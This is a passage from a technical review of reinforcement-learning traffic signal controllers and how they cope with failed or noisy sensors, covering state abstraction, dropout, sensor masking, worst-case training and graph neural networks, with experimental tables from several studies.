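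Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, set out five kinds of exact abstraction for Markov decision processes. One kind merges states only if every action has the same optimal Q-value in each of them, so a controller that receives only the merged states can still act optimally. For example, if two lanes of a signal phase are interchangeable, queues of 8 and 6 are equivalent to queues of 6 and 8, and the controller can treat them as one state without performing worse.

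Real states rarely match so exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved what happens when the match is only approximate. If the optimal Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, then the best policy for the merged problem satisfies

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V*(s) is the total discounted reward of the best policy with full information, V(s) is the total for the policy based on merged states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the proof, merging changes the Q-values only slightly, so the action that looks best after merging is nearly the best in the original problem, and the small losses from each decision add up to no more than the bound.

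With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05, which is 0.5% of the possible range of Q-values. Abel and colleagues also give a bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions, but it grows with the number of original states. For an intersection with more than 10²¹ states, it would be useless unless the merged states matched almost perfectly.

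The maximum rule almost certainly violates the condition if the goal is to minimize total delay. If a phase stays red for ten seconds, 12 waiting vehicles accumulate 120 vehicle-seconds of delay and 48 accumulate 480, so the two states should have quite different Q-values. But Rodrigues and Azevedo's reward depends only on the longest queue in each phase, so it is the same for both states, and merging loses much less by that measure. The lost detail matters mainly because their reward is only a proxy for what drivers care about.

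*Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) shows that, in a simplified intersection, minimizing the average queue across all lanes is equivalent to minimizing average travel time, and that the number of vehicles on each lane plus the current phase is enough to describe how traffic evolves. The maximum keeps only one of those lane counts per phase, so reducing it does not necessarily reduce average travel time.

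Experiments suggest finer detail usually brings a modest gain. In *Optimizing Traffic Signal Control using High-Dimensional State Representation* (2024), an image-like description of a three-intersection network reduced average waiting time by 3.3% compared with the best compact description. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) used simple detector occupancies, citing earlier evidence that denser inputs add little at an isolated intersection. In the CoordLight experiments, by contrast, Zhang, Goel and colleagues found a notable improvement in queues, speed and travel time when they replaced plain vehicle counts with their six numbers per lane. None of these studies merged the lanes of each phase by taking their maximum, so they give only a rough idea of how much performance this merging loses.

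### The 2019 experiment

Rodrigues and Azevedo tested their design in AIMSUN, a commercial simulator that models how individual drivers accelerate and brake. They took traffic demand from five-minute loop-detector counts at a real intersection with the same layout, recorded between 7:00 and 11:00 on an ordinary weekday. About 1,170 vehicles entered per half hour. Each episode covered those four hours, including a ten-minute warm-up. A run lasted at most 80 episodes, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

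The controller used a *dueling* deep Q-network. This kind of network estimates the general value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average A(s, ·)

Subtracting the average advantage makes training more stable. The network had two hidden layers, and the researchers trained versions with and without unit dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They tried both *phase selection*, the ten-second choice of phase described earlier, and *time extension*, in which the controller keeps a fixed order of phases and, at the end of each cycle, can lengthen or shorten one phase's green by five seconds. They used only phase selection in the failure tests.

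The failure tests used the same demand. Failures A and B are the burst settings described earlier, A with short outages and B with long ones. Failure C is the two-hour outage of a single sensor.

In one form of each scenario, individual lane readings failed before the controller took the maximum. In the other, the merged phase inputs failed, so a single failure removed all the queue data for a phase. These failures occurred during training. The table gives averages in seconds over the last ten episodes, with standard deviations in brackets.

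| Scenario | Controller | What fails | Travel time | Delay | Stop time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Fixed timings | Nothing | 341.1 (0.7) | 274.4 (0.7) | 253.6 (0.7) |
| Base | Actuated | Nothing | 300.4 (4.5) | 233.7 (4.6) | 211.3 (4.3) |
| Base | Time extension | Nothing | 331.9 (6.6) | 265.2 (6.6) | 248.4 (6.4) |
| Base | Phase selection | Nothing | 202.0 (5.3) | 135.3 (5.3) | 119.3 (5.1) |
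| A | Phase selection, no dropout | Lane readings | 314.5 (13.1) | 247.8 (13.1) | 227.3 (12.6) |
| A | Phase selection, dropout | Lane readings | 222.3 (3.0) | 155.6 (3.0) | 138.9 (3.0) |
| A | Phase selection, no dropout | Phase inputs | 355.0 (18.2) | 288.2 (18.1) | 267.4 (17.6) |
| A | Phase selection, dropout | Phase inputs | 286.3 (13.7) | 219.6 (13.7) | 201.3 (13.4) |
| B | Phase selection, no dropout | Lane readings | 258.6 (18.2) | 191.8 (18.2) | 173.9 (17.7) |
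| B | Phase selection, dropout | Lane readings | 233.4 (7.5) | 166.6 (7.6) | 149.4 (7.5) |
| B | Phase selection, no dropout | Phase inputs | 436.8 (52.5) | 370.0 (52.5) | 348.7 (52.0) |
| B | Phase selection, dropout | Phase inputs | 280.8 (31.0) | 214.1 (31.0) | 195.6 (30.5) |
| C | Phase selection, no dropout | Lane readings | 222.9 (3.2) | 156.1 (3.2) | 138.6 (3.1) |
| C | Phase selection, dropout | Lane readings | 214.6 (4.6) | 147.8 (4.6) | 131.6 (4.5) |
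| C | Phase selection, no dropout | Phase inputs | 241.0 (4.2) | 174.2 (4.2) | 156.8 (4.0) |
| C | Phase selection, dropout | Phase inputs | 234.3 (8.8) | 167.6 (8.8) | 149.4 (8.1) |

Delay is always about 67 seconds less than travel time, presumably because a trip without any waiting takes about 67 seconds. Delay therefore adds no evidence beyond travel time, but the same change is a larger percentage of delay.

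A single failure could still lengthen travel times after merging. In Failure C, only one of sixteen lane readings was missing for half the episode, and without dropout training the average travel time was 21 seconds longer than in the base scenario. That average includes vehicles that passed before and after the outage, so the increase during the outage was probably larger.

With lane readings and no dropout, the short outages of Failure A also did more harm than the long outages of Failure B, by 56 seconds. This is surprising because a hidden queue has longer to grow in Failure B. It may be because each sensor fails and recovers ten times as often in Failure A, which would produce more false jumps in the reward if the researchers calculated it from the faulty readings. With dropout, the long outages did slightly more harm.

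### What the before-and-after contrast measures

Without dropout, moving the failure from the lane readings to the merged inputs raised travel time from 314.5 to 355.0 seconds in Failure A, from 258.6 to 436.8 in Failure B, and from 222.9 to 241.0 in Failure C. With dropout, travel time also rose in all three scenarios. The increases are much too large to come from random variation between ten runs. Rodrigues and Azevedo took them as confirmation that the maximum is "an important first step" towards a robust controller.

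But every controller in the table uses the maximum. The contrast changes which data fail, while the design stays the same. For Failures A and B, suppose the sixteen lanes divide evenly among the four phases. The expected loss is then one sixth of the lane data in both forms of the test. What differs is how the losses cluster:

| | Lane readings fail | Phase inputs fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of lane data missing | 17% | 17% |
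| Chance that a given phase has no queue data | 0.08% | 17% |
| Chance that at least one phase has no queue data | 0.3% | 52% |

The experiment therefore shows that losing all the readings for one phase is worse than losing the same number of readings scattered across phases. This matters for real intersections, where one camera may cover a whole approach. In Failure C, the second form also removes more data, because it removes the readings for a whole phase instead of one lane.

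Measuring the benefit of merging would require a second controller that receives all sixteen lane queues and is trained and tested with the same lane failures. This controller might do worse, because it would have to learn many more combinations of missing readings. It might also do better, because it could learn to take the maximum itself and still use the extra detail when the sensors work. A network can calculate a maximum because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), and the standard units in Rodrigues and Azevedo's hidden layers compute the second term.

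Nguyen and colleagues later listed state aggregation among the methods that Rodrigues and Azevedo used to improve resilience, but the 2019 results don't isolate its effect from those of the elapsed-time inputs and training on failures.

Studies from 2026 come close to the missing test, but they tend to vary either the inputs or the failures. *Sim2Signal* (2026) tests a signal controller at sensor failure rates from 5% to 70% and compares ways of transferring it from one simulated setting to another. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) tests unfamiliar traffic demand at a single intersection and leaves sensor failures to future work.

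*When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct recent comparison of lane data with phase data, though it involves no sensor failures. The study tested general-purpose AI models that choose from a list of options and have no training in traffic control. In one comparison, average waiting time was 296.70 seconds when a model received a raw list of lanes and 3.65 seconds when it received the data grouped by phase. The grouped version also included the time since each phase last had green, so the improvement could come from either change. The gap would probably be much smaller for the reinforcement-learning controllers that Rodrigues and Azevedo studied, because they can learn during training which lanes belong to which phase, while an untrained model has to work this out.

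## Dropout and training with failed sensors

Besides merging lane readings, Rodrigues and Azevedo trained their controller with failing sensors and used dropout in its neural network. They tested the same controller with and without dropout under the same failures, so their experiment can show whether dropout helps. They made no such comparison for merging.

Researchers use the word "dropout" for several different methods. *Unit dropout* randomly switches off units inside the network during training, while the sensors keep working. *Sensor masking* randomly removes input readings, so the controller is trained to act without them. *Worst-case training* also removes or distorts readings, but concentrates on those whose loss or distortion harms performance most. If one camera covers a whole approach to an intersection, unit dropout would practically never hide everything the camera reports.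 Sensor masking would hide the camera's readings in a fixed share of training episodes. Worst-case training would hide them more and more often for as long as the controller performed badly without them.

### How unit dropout works

In each training pass, unit dropout switches off every unit in a layer with probability p. If unit i would normally output h(i), the next layer receives

h̃(i) = m(i) × h(i) / (1 − p)

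where m(i) is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average output unchanged. With p = 0.25, a unit that would output 6 gives 0 a quarter of the time and 8 the rest of the time, which averages 6. After training, designers normally turn dropout off and use the whole network.

Rodrigues and Azevedo give the standard argument for why dropout should help. Units in a network can co-adapt, meaning each becomes useful only in combination with particular others. Dropout discourages this because any unit may be missing during training, so the network learns several ways to estimate each Q-value from different combinations of inputs and in effect averages them. When one sensor fails, the estimates that use other sensors should limit the error.

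Training encourages this spreading because it penalizes errors, and spreading reduces the errors that dropout causes. Suppose the network needs to represent a queue of 8 vehicles. If it uses a single unit with an output of 8, dropout at p = 0.25 gives the result a standard deviation of 4.6 vehicles. Averaging four such units halves the standard deviation to 2.3.

But all four units could take their value from the same detector, in which case they would protect the network against losing a unit but not against the detector failing. Rodrigues and Azevedo applied dropout between the layers of the network, apparently without dropping any sensor inputs. Unit dropout therefore only indirectly encourages the network to use several sensors, and it probably works better when the training data also contain sensor failures that reward the network for doing so.

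In reinforcement learning, random errors from dropout can feed back into training because the training target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), contains the network's own estimates. This risk is absent when a network learns from fixed examples. Suppose all four phases have a true Q-value of −365, and dropout adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 to each. The highest of the four estimates will average about −355, which makes the target roughly 10 too high before discounting. If this happens in every state and γ is 0.9, the errors build up until the Q-values are about 93 too high. In practice the inflation would differ between phases, which can change their ranking and make training unstable.

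A designer can avoid this by turning dropout off when calculating the targets. Rodrigues and Azevedo don't say whether they did, but their results show no sign of instability. In four of the six failure tests, their ten runs varied less with dropout than without it.

### What dropout added in the 2019 experiment

When individual lane readings failed in short bursts (Failure A), dropout cut the average travel time from 314.5 to 222.3 seconds. When whole phase inputs failed for long periods (Failure B), it cut the average from 436.8 to 280.8 seconds. The phase-selection controller took 202.0 seconds with every sensor working, and Rodrigues and Azevedo report that dropout made little difference in that case. Subtracting 202.0 gives the travel time that each failure added, in seconds:

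| Scenario | What fails | Added without dropout | Added with dropout | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short outages | Lane readings | 112.5 | 20.3 | 82% |
| A: short outages | Phase inputs | 153.0 | 84.3 | 45% |
| B: long outages | Lane readings | 56.6 | 31.4 | 45% |
| B: long outages | Phase inputs | 234.8 | 78.8 | 66% |
| C: one outage | Lane reading | 20.9 | 12.6 | 40% |
| C: one outage | Phase input | 39.0 | 32.3 | 17% |

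Dropout helped in every test, though the last difference is small enough that chance may account for part of it. Without dropout, the controller did worse than fixed timings (341.1 seconds) in both burst scenarios when phase inputs failed. It also did worse than actuated control with perfect detectors (300.4 seconds) in those two tests and in Failure A with lane readings. With dropout, it beat both conventional controllers in all six tests, so it had not passed its break-even point at this missing rate of about 17%.

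The size of the gain follows no obvious pattern. Dropout removed a larger share of the damage from short outages than from long ones with lane readings, but the reverse was true with phase inputs. That difference doesn't follow from the co-adaptation argument. Dropout may also have helped more generally by keeping the network from overfitting to training data corrupted by the failures.

Both versions of the controller trained with failures, so these gains are in addition to any benefit from that training. Rodrigues and Azevedo tested the effect of training with failures separately, under the short outages of Failure A. A controller trained without failures was sensitive to small changes in its inputs and sometimes performed extremely badly, while one trained with failures learned to cope. They present this comparison in a graph without average travel times and don't say whether the controller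 trained without failures used dropout, so it is unclear whether dropout alone would protect a controller trained only on working sensors, which is what a city would get if it bought one trained in an ordinary simulator.

The travel times also come from the last ten training episodes, so the failures had the same frequency and length as those the controller had trained on. The results therefore don't show how it would handle a detector that fails for a week. Retraining for new conditions might be quick, however. In a related test, Rodrigues and Azevedo trained a controller for 40 episodes on ordinary traffic, then switched to a surge in demand like that after a concert. The controller adapted within a couple of episodes. They recommend the same approach for sensor failures but report no results for it.

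### Removing whole sensors during training

In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) applied sensor masking to reinforcement learning and called it Sensor Dropout. Their controller drove a car in a racing simulator using three sources of data: ten physical measurements such as speed and position, laser scans of the track, and camera images. During training, they chose at random, with equal probability, among the seven combinations in which at least one source works, so each source was available 4/7 (57%) of the time.

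Removing a large source leaves the network with much weaker input overall, so Liu and colleagues multiplied the remaining values by

α = (number of values from all sources) / (number of values from working sources)

The camera supplied 87.9% of the values, so when it was off, the remaining values were multiplied by about 8. This keeps the total signal roughly constant, but it requires that the failure has already been detected. In their tests, Liu and colleagues assumed that the system had detected it.

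They compared this method with unit dropout and with no dropout. Unit dropout made the policy somewhat better at handling random sensor failures, but masking whole sensors worked better. The difference was clearest when the camera was unavailable. The policies trained with unit dropout or no dropout then lost most of their performance, while the policy trained with sensor masking could still drive using only the ten physical measurements.

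Dropout that removes readings independently prepares a controller poorly for the failure of a device that supplies many of them. CoordLight, for example, uses six numbers for each traffic lane. If training removed each number independently half the time, all six would disappear together in only 1 of 64 cases, and all 24 from a camera covering four lanes would disappear in about 1 of 17 million. A controller could train for a very long time without encountering a camera failure. Masking therefore needs to remove readings in groups that share a device, a cable or a power supply.

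Liu and colleagues also report that random errors in the readings lowered the masked policy's score by 9.8% and a baseline's by 51.7%. The baseline used three separate policies, one per source, and another network that chose between them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of masking from that of combining the sources in one network.

Masking doesn't ensure that the policy acts consistently when the available sensors change. A car might steer slightly left with its camera and slightly right without it, so it would jerk whenever the camera cut out. Liu and colleagues added a training penalty for such disagreement and measured the variance in steering across sensor combinations with two learning algorithms. With the first, masking alone reduced the variance from 0.333 to 0.030, and the penalty made little further difference. With the second, masking reduced it only from 0.118 to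 0.082, and the penalty brought it down to 0.014. At an intersection, similar disagreement could make the controller's preferred phase flip back and forth as a detector cuts in and out, and each needless switch would add another three-second yellow.

### What masking costs, and how long each mask should last

Masking makes training harder, which could make the controller perform worse when all its sensors work. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* on six simulated driving and navigation tasks. Their controllers used a *world model*, a network that learns to predict the next sensor readings. With masking, the controllers improved more slowly at first, but by the end they scored about as well as normally trained controllers or slightly better, and their results varied less. Liu and colleagues found that masking slightly lowered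 final training scores.

The two also varied the amount of missing data differently. Zollicoffer and colleagues first drew the number of inputs to hide, from none to all but one, and then chose which ones, so the controller trained equally often on nearly complete and nearly empty inputs.

However, they redrew the mask at every step, whereas real outages persist. A policy that uses only its current readings reacts to a missing value in the same way whether the sensor failed a second ago or an hour ago, but a long outage exposes it to different traffic conditions. If a lane's reading disappears for only one ten-second step, the hidden queue has no time to grow, so the controller never learns what to do about 30 vehicles waiting behind a failed detector. The bursts in Rodrigues and Azevedo's training do create such queues. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the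 next, would have even more to learn from long outages.

Research on walking robots also suggests that a controller should be trained with missing readings while it is acting. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) trained a controller for a four-legged robot in two stages and tried masking rates of 0, 25, 50 and 75% in each. Without masking, the controller performed very well with complete readings but badly with missing ones. The masking rate in the second stage mattered more than the rate in the first. The paper's explanation is that the controller interacted with its simulated surroundings in the second stage, so it could learn to correct for the consequences of missing data.

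Masking teaches a controller to cope with missing readings, but does not necessarily teach it to cope with misleading ones. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that an earlier method based only on random masking remained sensitive to glare, which turned whole images white, and to latency, which repeated old images. A delayed image looks normal, so the controller has no cue to disregard it. Their method, which combined masking with a check for readings that were surprising under the world model, was more robust.

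### Does the training rate have to match the real one?

The most detailed test of masking rates comes from fusion research. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for DIII-D, a fusion device in California that confines plasma with magnetic fields. The controller adjusts the power supplies of the magnetic coils to give the plasma a target shape. It reads 114 magnetic sensors that can fail, along with the coil currents, the plasma current and the target shape.

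At the start of each training episode, Sorokin and colleagues disabled each of the 114 sensors with probability p for the whole episode, which lasted up to one second. They trained controllers with p at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and tested all of them in simulation on 120 plasma shapes, disabling the 33 sensors (28.9%) that were broken during experiments at DIII-D. They also trained one controller with exactly these 33 sensors disabled. The table includes a controller from another part of the study, which they trained without masking and tested in the same way. Dashes mark values that they give only in a graph.

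| Masking in training | Mean shape error (cm) | Spread of x-point error across shapes (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | – |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | – | 18.2 |
| Exact set of broken sensors | 3.4 | – |

The x-point is where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, and a large error there can mean that the plasma has lost its intended configuration. This happened for some shapes at masking rates of 0.5 and 0.7. The controller trained at 0.5 was therefore much less dependable than the one trained at 0.3, although its mean shape error was slightly lower. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that 0.3 suits the device because it is close to the real missing rate. By their figures, a controller trained to handle any set of failures is 0.7 cm less accurate than one trained for the exact fault.

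Simple probability supports the argument for matching the masking rate to the real failure rate. With 33 sensors broken, 81 still work. At a masking rate of 0.3, an average of 80 sensors work in each training episode, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 81 is typical. At 0.1, the average is 103 and the standard deviation about 3, so the controller would almost never train with as few as 81. At 0.5, the average is 57, and it would almost never train with as many as 81. When there are many sensors, masking each one independently at a fixed rate produces a narrow range of conditions. Varying the rate during training, as Zollicoffer and colleagues in effect did from step to step, would cover a wider range without anyone having to guess the real rate.

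But this account doesn't explain why the unmasked controller, which had never trained with a missing sensor, did as well as the one trained at the supposedly ideal masking rate of 0.3. On this set of broken sensors, then, the study doesn't show that masking at 0.3 was better than no masking. Sorokin and colleagues use the unmasked controller as the reference for a different comparison and don't discuss what its result implies for masking. They also appear to have trained only one controller per setting, so luck in training may explain some of the differences, including the poor result at 0.1. The 114 sensors overlap a good deal in what they measure, which may be why losing 33 of them did so little harm.

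Losing more sensors did increase the error. With about half of its sensors, the controller trained at a masking rate of 0.3 had an error of 8.1 cm when the researchers chose the remaining sensors at random and 5.7 cm when they kept those that most affected its estimate of the plasma's shape. The controllers trained at 0.5 and 0.7 performed best with some sensors switched off, because such heavy masking had left little complete data in their training.

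Sorokin and colleagues also ran the controller on the real device with a fixed set of sensors masked. The mean shape error ranged from 2.6 to 3.4 cm across three test settings. The masked sensors stayed the same throughout each run, so this experiment didn't test what happens when a sensor fails partway through. In a separate simulator, the conventional controller was more accurate than the learned one in all three settings, but the researchers didn't compare the two as sensors fail.

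### Whether the controller knows which readings are missing

The plasma controller received no list of broken sensors. Sorokin and colleagues replaced each missing reading with that sensor's running average, and the controller had to infer from the overall pattern which readings were real. At a traffic signal, this method would replace a dead detector's reading with a typical queue of perhaps six vehicles. That is much safer than a false zero, because the lane would keep getting some green time. But the controller couldn't distinguish a missing reading from a lane that really contained six vehicles.

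A more direct solution is to add a flag for each reading, set to 1 if the reading is missing and 0 if it is present. An empty lane then gives the pair (0, 0) and a failed detector gives (0, 1), so the network can respond differently to each. The flags double the number of sensor inputs and require real-time fault detection, which is easy when a device stops transmitting but harder when it keeps sending plausible numbers.

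### Training on the most damaging failures

Random masking trains the controller equally on the loss of each sensor, although some losses do far more harm than others. In *ADMISSABLE*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to concentrate training on the most harmful losses. They trained controllers for three simulated walking robots with one input missing throughout each episode. They replaced that input with zero and used flags to tell the controller which one was missing.

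The aim is to find the policy π that does best when the most important input u is missing:

max over π of [ min over u of V(π, u) ]

Every 5,000 steps, Stahlhofen and colleagues ran test episodes to estimate V(π, u), the policy's expected total reward without input u, for each input. They chose the missing input for later episodes with a probability proportional to 1 / V(π, u), apart from small adjustments that prevent division by zero. Suppose a robot with three inputs scores 1,000 without the first, 2,000 without the second and 4,000 without the third. The first would be missing in 57% of the following episodes, the second in 29% and the third in 14%. As the robot learned to manage without the first input, the first input's share would fall. The researchers expected that the simpler method of always removing the input whose loss reduced reward most would make training unstable and cause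 the controller to forget how to handle the other losses.

The comparison controllers were trained with every input equally likely to be missing. In all three tasks, the targeted training gave a higher worst-case score, which is the score without whichever input mattered most. The advantage grew with the number of inputs, which was 11 in Hopper, 17 in Walker and 105 in Ant. In Ant, the comparison controllers failed catastrophically when they lost their most important input.

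The number of inputs is a plausible reason. Random masking removes each input in 9% of episodes when there are 11 inputs, but in less than 1% when there are 105, so the larger controller trains very little without the input it relies on most. Its average score could still be good despite this weakness, because the other 104 possible failures might do little harm.

This result covers only the worst case. Stahlhofen and colleagues do not report average scores across all possible missing inputs, so random masking could still be better for random faults. For a traffic signal, the worst case matters if one detector covers the busiest approach. In that case, the operator could also install a second detector there.

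The method would be hard to extend to many simultaneous failures because it tests every possible loss separately. With 105 inputs, there are 5,460 possible pairs and more than 10²⁸ possible sets of 33, the number of broken sensors at DIII-D. A training method for that many failures would have to search for harmful combinations instead of testing them all.

### Training with noisy queue counts

Training with inaccurate readings can also prepare a controller for sensor errors. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Tan, Sharma and Sarkar (2020) simulated an intersection where a busy north–south road crosses a quieter east–west one. They trained some controllers on exact queue counts and others on counts with random errors of up to about five vehicles in either direction. No count could fall below zero. Speeds and detector activations stayed exact.

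The table shows average rewards for five sets of inputs, all of which also included the current signal phase. Rewards closer to zero are better. Each reward is an average over 25 tests, five on each of five trained controllers.

| Inputs | Trained on exact counts, tested on exact | Trained on exact counts, tested with noise | Trained with noise, tested on exact | Trained with noise, tested with noise |
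| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queues | −2.4 | −8.3 | −6.9 | −3.7 |
| Queues and detector activations | −3.1 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −2.7 |
| Differences between queues | −2.6 | −6.6 | −5.5 | −3.3 |
| Queues and speeds | −3.9 | −5.1 | −6.1 | −2.8 |
| Queues, speeds and activations | −4.3 | −12.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 |

Training with noise helped a great deal when the counts were noisy. On exact counts, however, the noise-trained controllers did worse than those trained without noise for four of the five input sets. The penalty for the queue-only controller nearly tripled, from −2.4 to −6.9. Tan and colleagues also tested intermediate noise levels and found that the noise-trained controllers did better with every input set once errors reached about three vehicles.

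The controller may do worse with exact counts because an empty lane often reads 2 or 3 in noisy training data, so the controller learns that such readings don't justify a green light. When the counts are exact, those readings mean real vehicles, which the controller then leaves waiting. As with heavy masking in the plasma study, training had made accurate data unfamiliar. An obvious remedy would be to train on a mix of exact and noisy episodes, but Tan and colleagues trained at only one noise level.

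In a controller that received speeds and activations as well as queue readings, training with noise spread the network's weights more evenly, so the controller depended less on particular queue readings and could use the other inputs. It performed almost equally well at every noise level. Its counterpart trained on exact counts did poorly even on exact counts, and Tan and colleagues suspect that it hadn't finished learning. The gap between the two therefore overstates the benefit of training with noise.

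They also tested these two controllers on a more realistic error. A truck can hide cars from a camera, which makes the count too low, or trigger a loop detector several times, which makes it too high. The simulation applied such errors to one lane group on the quieter road whenever a truck approached. With one truck for every five cars, the controller trained on exact counts had an average reward of −25.9 when cars were undercounted, and the one trained with noise had −20.2. When cars were overcounted, the averages were −85.3 and −18.3, respectively.

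Overcounting was probably so harmful because it drew green time away from the busy road, which carried about five times as much traffic. Some of the controllers trained on exact counts also failed badly, which lowered their average. With overcounting, the median reward was −30.2 for controllers trained on exact counts and −18.0 for those trained with noise. Training with noise therefore typically helped much less than the averages suggest, but it also prevented the worst outcomes.

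### When exposure does not help

The results for traffic incidents are less encouraging, as training with incidents made no consistent difference. Nguyen and colleagues built a simulation framework called T-REX and trained three types of controller on five road networks, once in normal traffic and once with random incidents that blocked lanes. They then tested both versions on incidents. The version trained with incidents had the shorter average travel time in seven of the 15 pairs and the longer in eight. Travel times also varied widely between tests, so many of the differences within pairs mean little.

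Nguyen and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting. Each training episode contained two incidents at random places and times, and a controller may have learned to handle those particular incidents rather than incidents in general. Differences in training length fit this explanation. IDQN and MPLight trained for 100 episodes, or about 200 incidents, and exposure to incidents helped them in three of ten cases. FMA2C, in which regional controllers set goals for individual intersections, trained for 1,400 episodes, or about 2,800 incidents, and exposure helped it in four of five. But FMA2C also has a different design, so the extra training may not be the reason.

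How the researchers chose the final controllers may also have contributed to the result. For each type, they kept the version with the lowest average travel time over ten consecutive training episodes. That probably selects a good policy in normal traffic, but with random incidents it may select a version whose ten episodes happened to have mild incidents.

Rodrigues and Azevedo had found a clear benefit from training with incidents, but their test was much easier. The incident blocked the same lanes at the same junction during the same two hours of every episode, so the controller was tested on the same incident it had trained on. Training with incidents seems to help when the test resembles the training, and the T-REX incidents varied far more.

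A controller may be easier to train for sensor failures than for incidents such as a blocked lane. An incident changes how traffic moves, and so changes the effect of each green light, while a dead detector changes only what the controller observes. The best response to a given queue stays the same, but the controller has to learn to estimate that queue from its remaining inputs. It can apply this skill to many different failures.

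Nguyen and colleagues conclude that exposure to incidents does not improve performance unless the controller is explicitly aware of them. But none of their controllers received a signal that an incident was under way, so whether awareness helps remains untested. Stahlhofen and colleagues flagged missing readings for all their controllers and Sorokin and colleagues for none, so neither study measures how much a controller gains from knowing which sensors have failed.

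## Graph neural networks that share readings across a network

Masking prepares a controller to act without a failed sensor, but it adds no information about the traffic that sensor would have measured. Nearby sensors can sometimes supply that information, since a queue in one lane often comes with queues in the lanes around it. A *graph neural network* uses these correlations by computing a representation of each part of the road network from its own readings and those of its neighbours.

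### Roads, lanes and vehicles as nodes

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. The simplest traffic graph has a node for each intersection and an edge for each road. Shi and colleagues built a finer one with four kinds of node:

| Node | Data it holds |
| --- | --- |
| Signal | Seconds since the last phase change |
| Connection (a permitted path from an entry lane to an exit lane) | Whether it has green now, how many phase changes remain until its next green, and whether its traffic has priority |
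| Lane | Length |
| Vehicle | Speed and position in the lane |

Edges link each vehicle to its lane and each lane to its connections. Every second, each signal either keeps its current phase or moves to the next one in its programme. Only the vehicle nodes hold sensor data, and the other nodes use data from the map and the signal's timing. Shi and colleagues also tested a coarser version that omits vehicle nodes and describes traffic lane by lane.

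### One step of graph convolution

Both versions are *graph convolutional networks*, which update all the nodes at once:

H(n+1) = σ( D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) H(n) W(n) )

H(n) is a table in which each row is one node's representation after n steps. A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. D is a diagonal matrix of each node's number of links. W(n) is a matrix of weights learned in training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. Designers usually also link every node to itself, because otherwise a node would lose its own reading at each step.

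The two D terms keep values from growing with the number of neighbours. They multiply each value passed between nodes i and j by 1 / √(d(i) × d(j)), where d is a node's number of links. The factor is 1/6 between a node with four links and one with nine.

Each step carries information one link further. A vehicle's speed reaches its lane in one step, the lane's connections in two and the signal in three. After the last step, a final layer converts the representation into Q-values. Shi and colleagues note that with two or three steps, a signal receives data only from its own intersection and the lanes directly attached to it. A graph this detailed therefore shares readings mostly within an intersection, and an intersection that loses all its sensors receives little data from its neighbours.

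### Three lanes and a false zero

Suppose three lanes with queues of 8, 6 and 7 are all linked to one another and to themselves. Each lane has three links, so every factor is 1/3. Leaving aside W and σ, one step gives each lane the average queue, 7.

If the third detector fails and reads zero, the average falls to 4.67. The value for that lane is then 2.33 too low instead of 7, but the values for the two lanes with working detectors are also 2.33 too low. Averaging spreads the error over three lanes without reducing the total.

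If the calculation skips the missing reading, the average is (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 again. This matches the true average exactly only because the missing queue equals the average of the other two. If the missing queue were 19, the true average would be 11, but skipping it would still give 7. Skipping removes the bias towards zero, but it can't recover an unusual queue.

To skip a missing reading, the controller needs to know that it is missing. The missingness flags described earlier mark these readings, and the network averages the flags along with the readings. In the example, one flag in three is set, and dividing the average reading by the fraction present gives 4.67 / (1 − 1/3) = 7, so later layers have enough information to learn the correction. Without flags, they cannot learn when a zero needs correcting.

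*Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) compares graph networks that received only zeros for missing values with ones that also received flags. Both were tested on classification tasks, such as labelling the condition of sensors in an electrical network. The table shows the area under the curve of accuracy (F1 score) against missing rate, so higher is better.

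| Sensor network | What goes missing | Zeros only | Zeros and flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrical | Single readings | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Electrical | All of a sensor's readings | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Air monitoring | Single readings | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Air monitoring | All of a sensor's readings | 0.74 | 0.81 |

On a medical dataset, flags made no difference for either kind of gap. Classification also lacks the feedback that makes a false zero so harmful at a traffic signal, so these scores are weak evidence of how much flags would reduce delay.

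The same study shows how test data can make a network look robust. In three standard text datasets, 90% to 99% of the values are already zero, and every method kept a high score until 85% to 90% of the entries were missing. A traffic simulation with mostly empty lanes would have the same flaw, because replacing an empty lane's reading with zero changes nothing.

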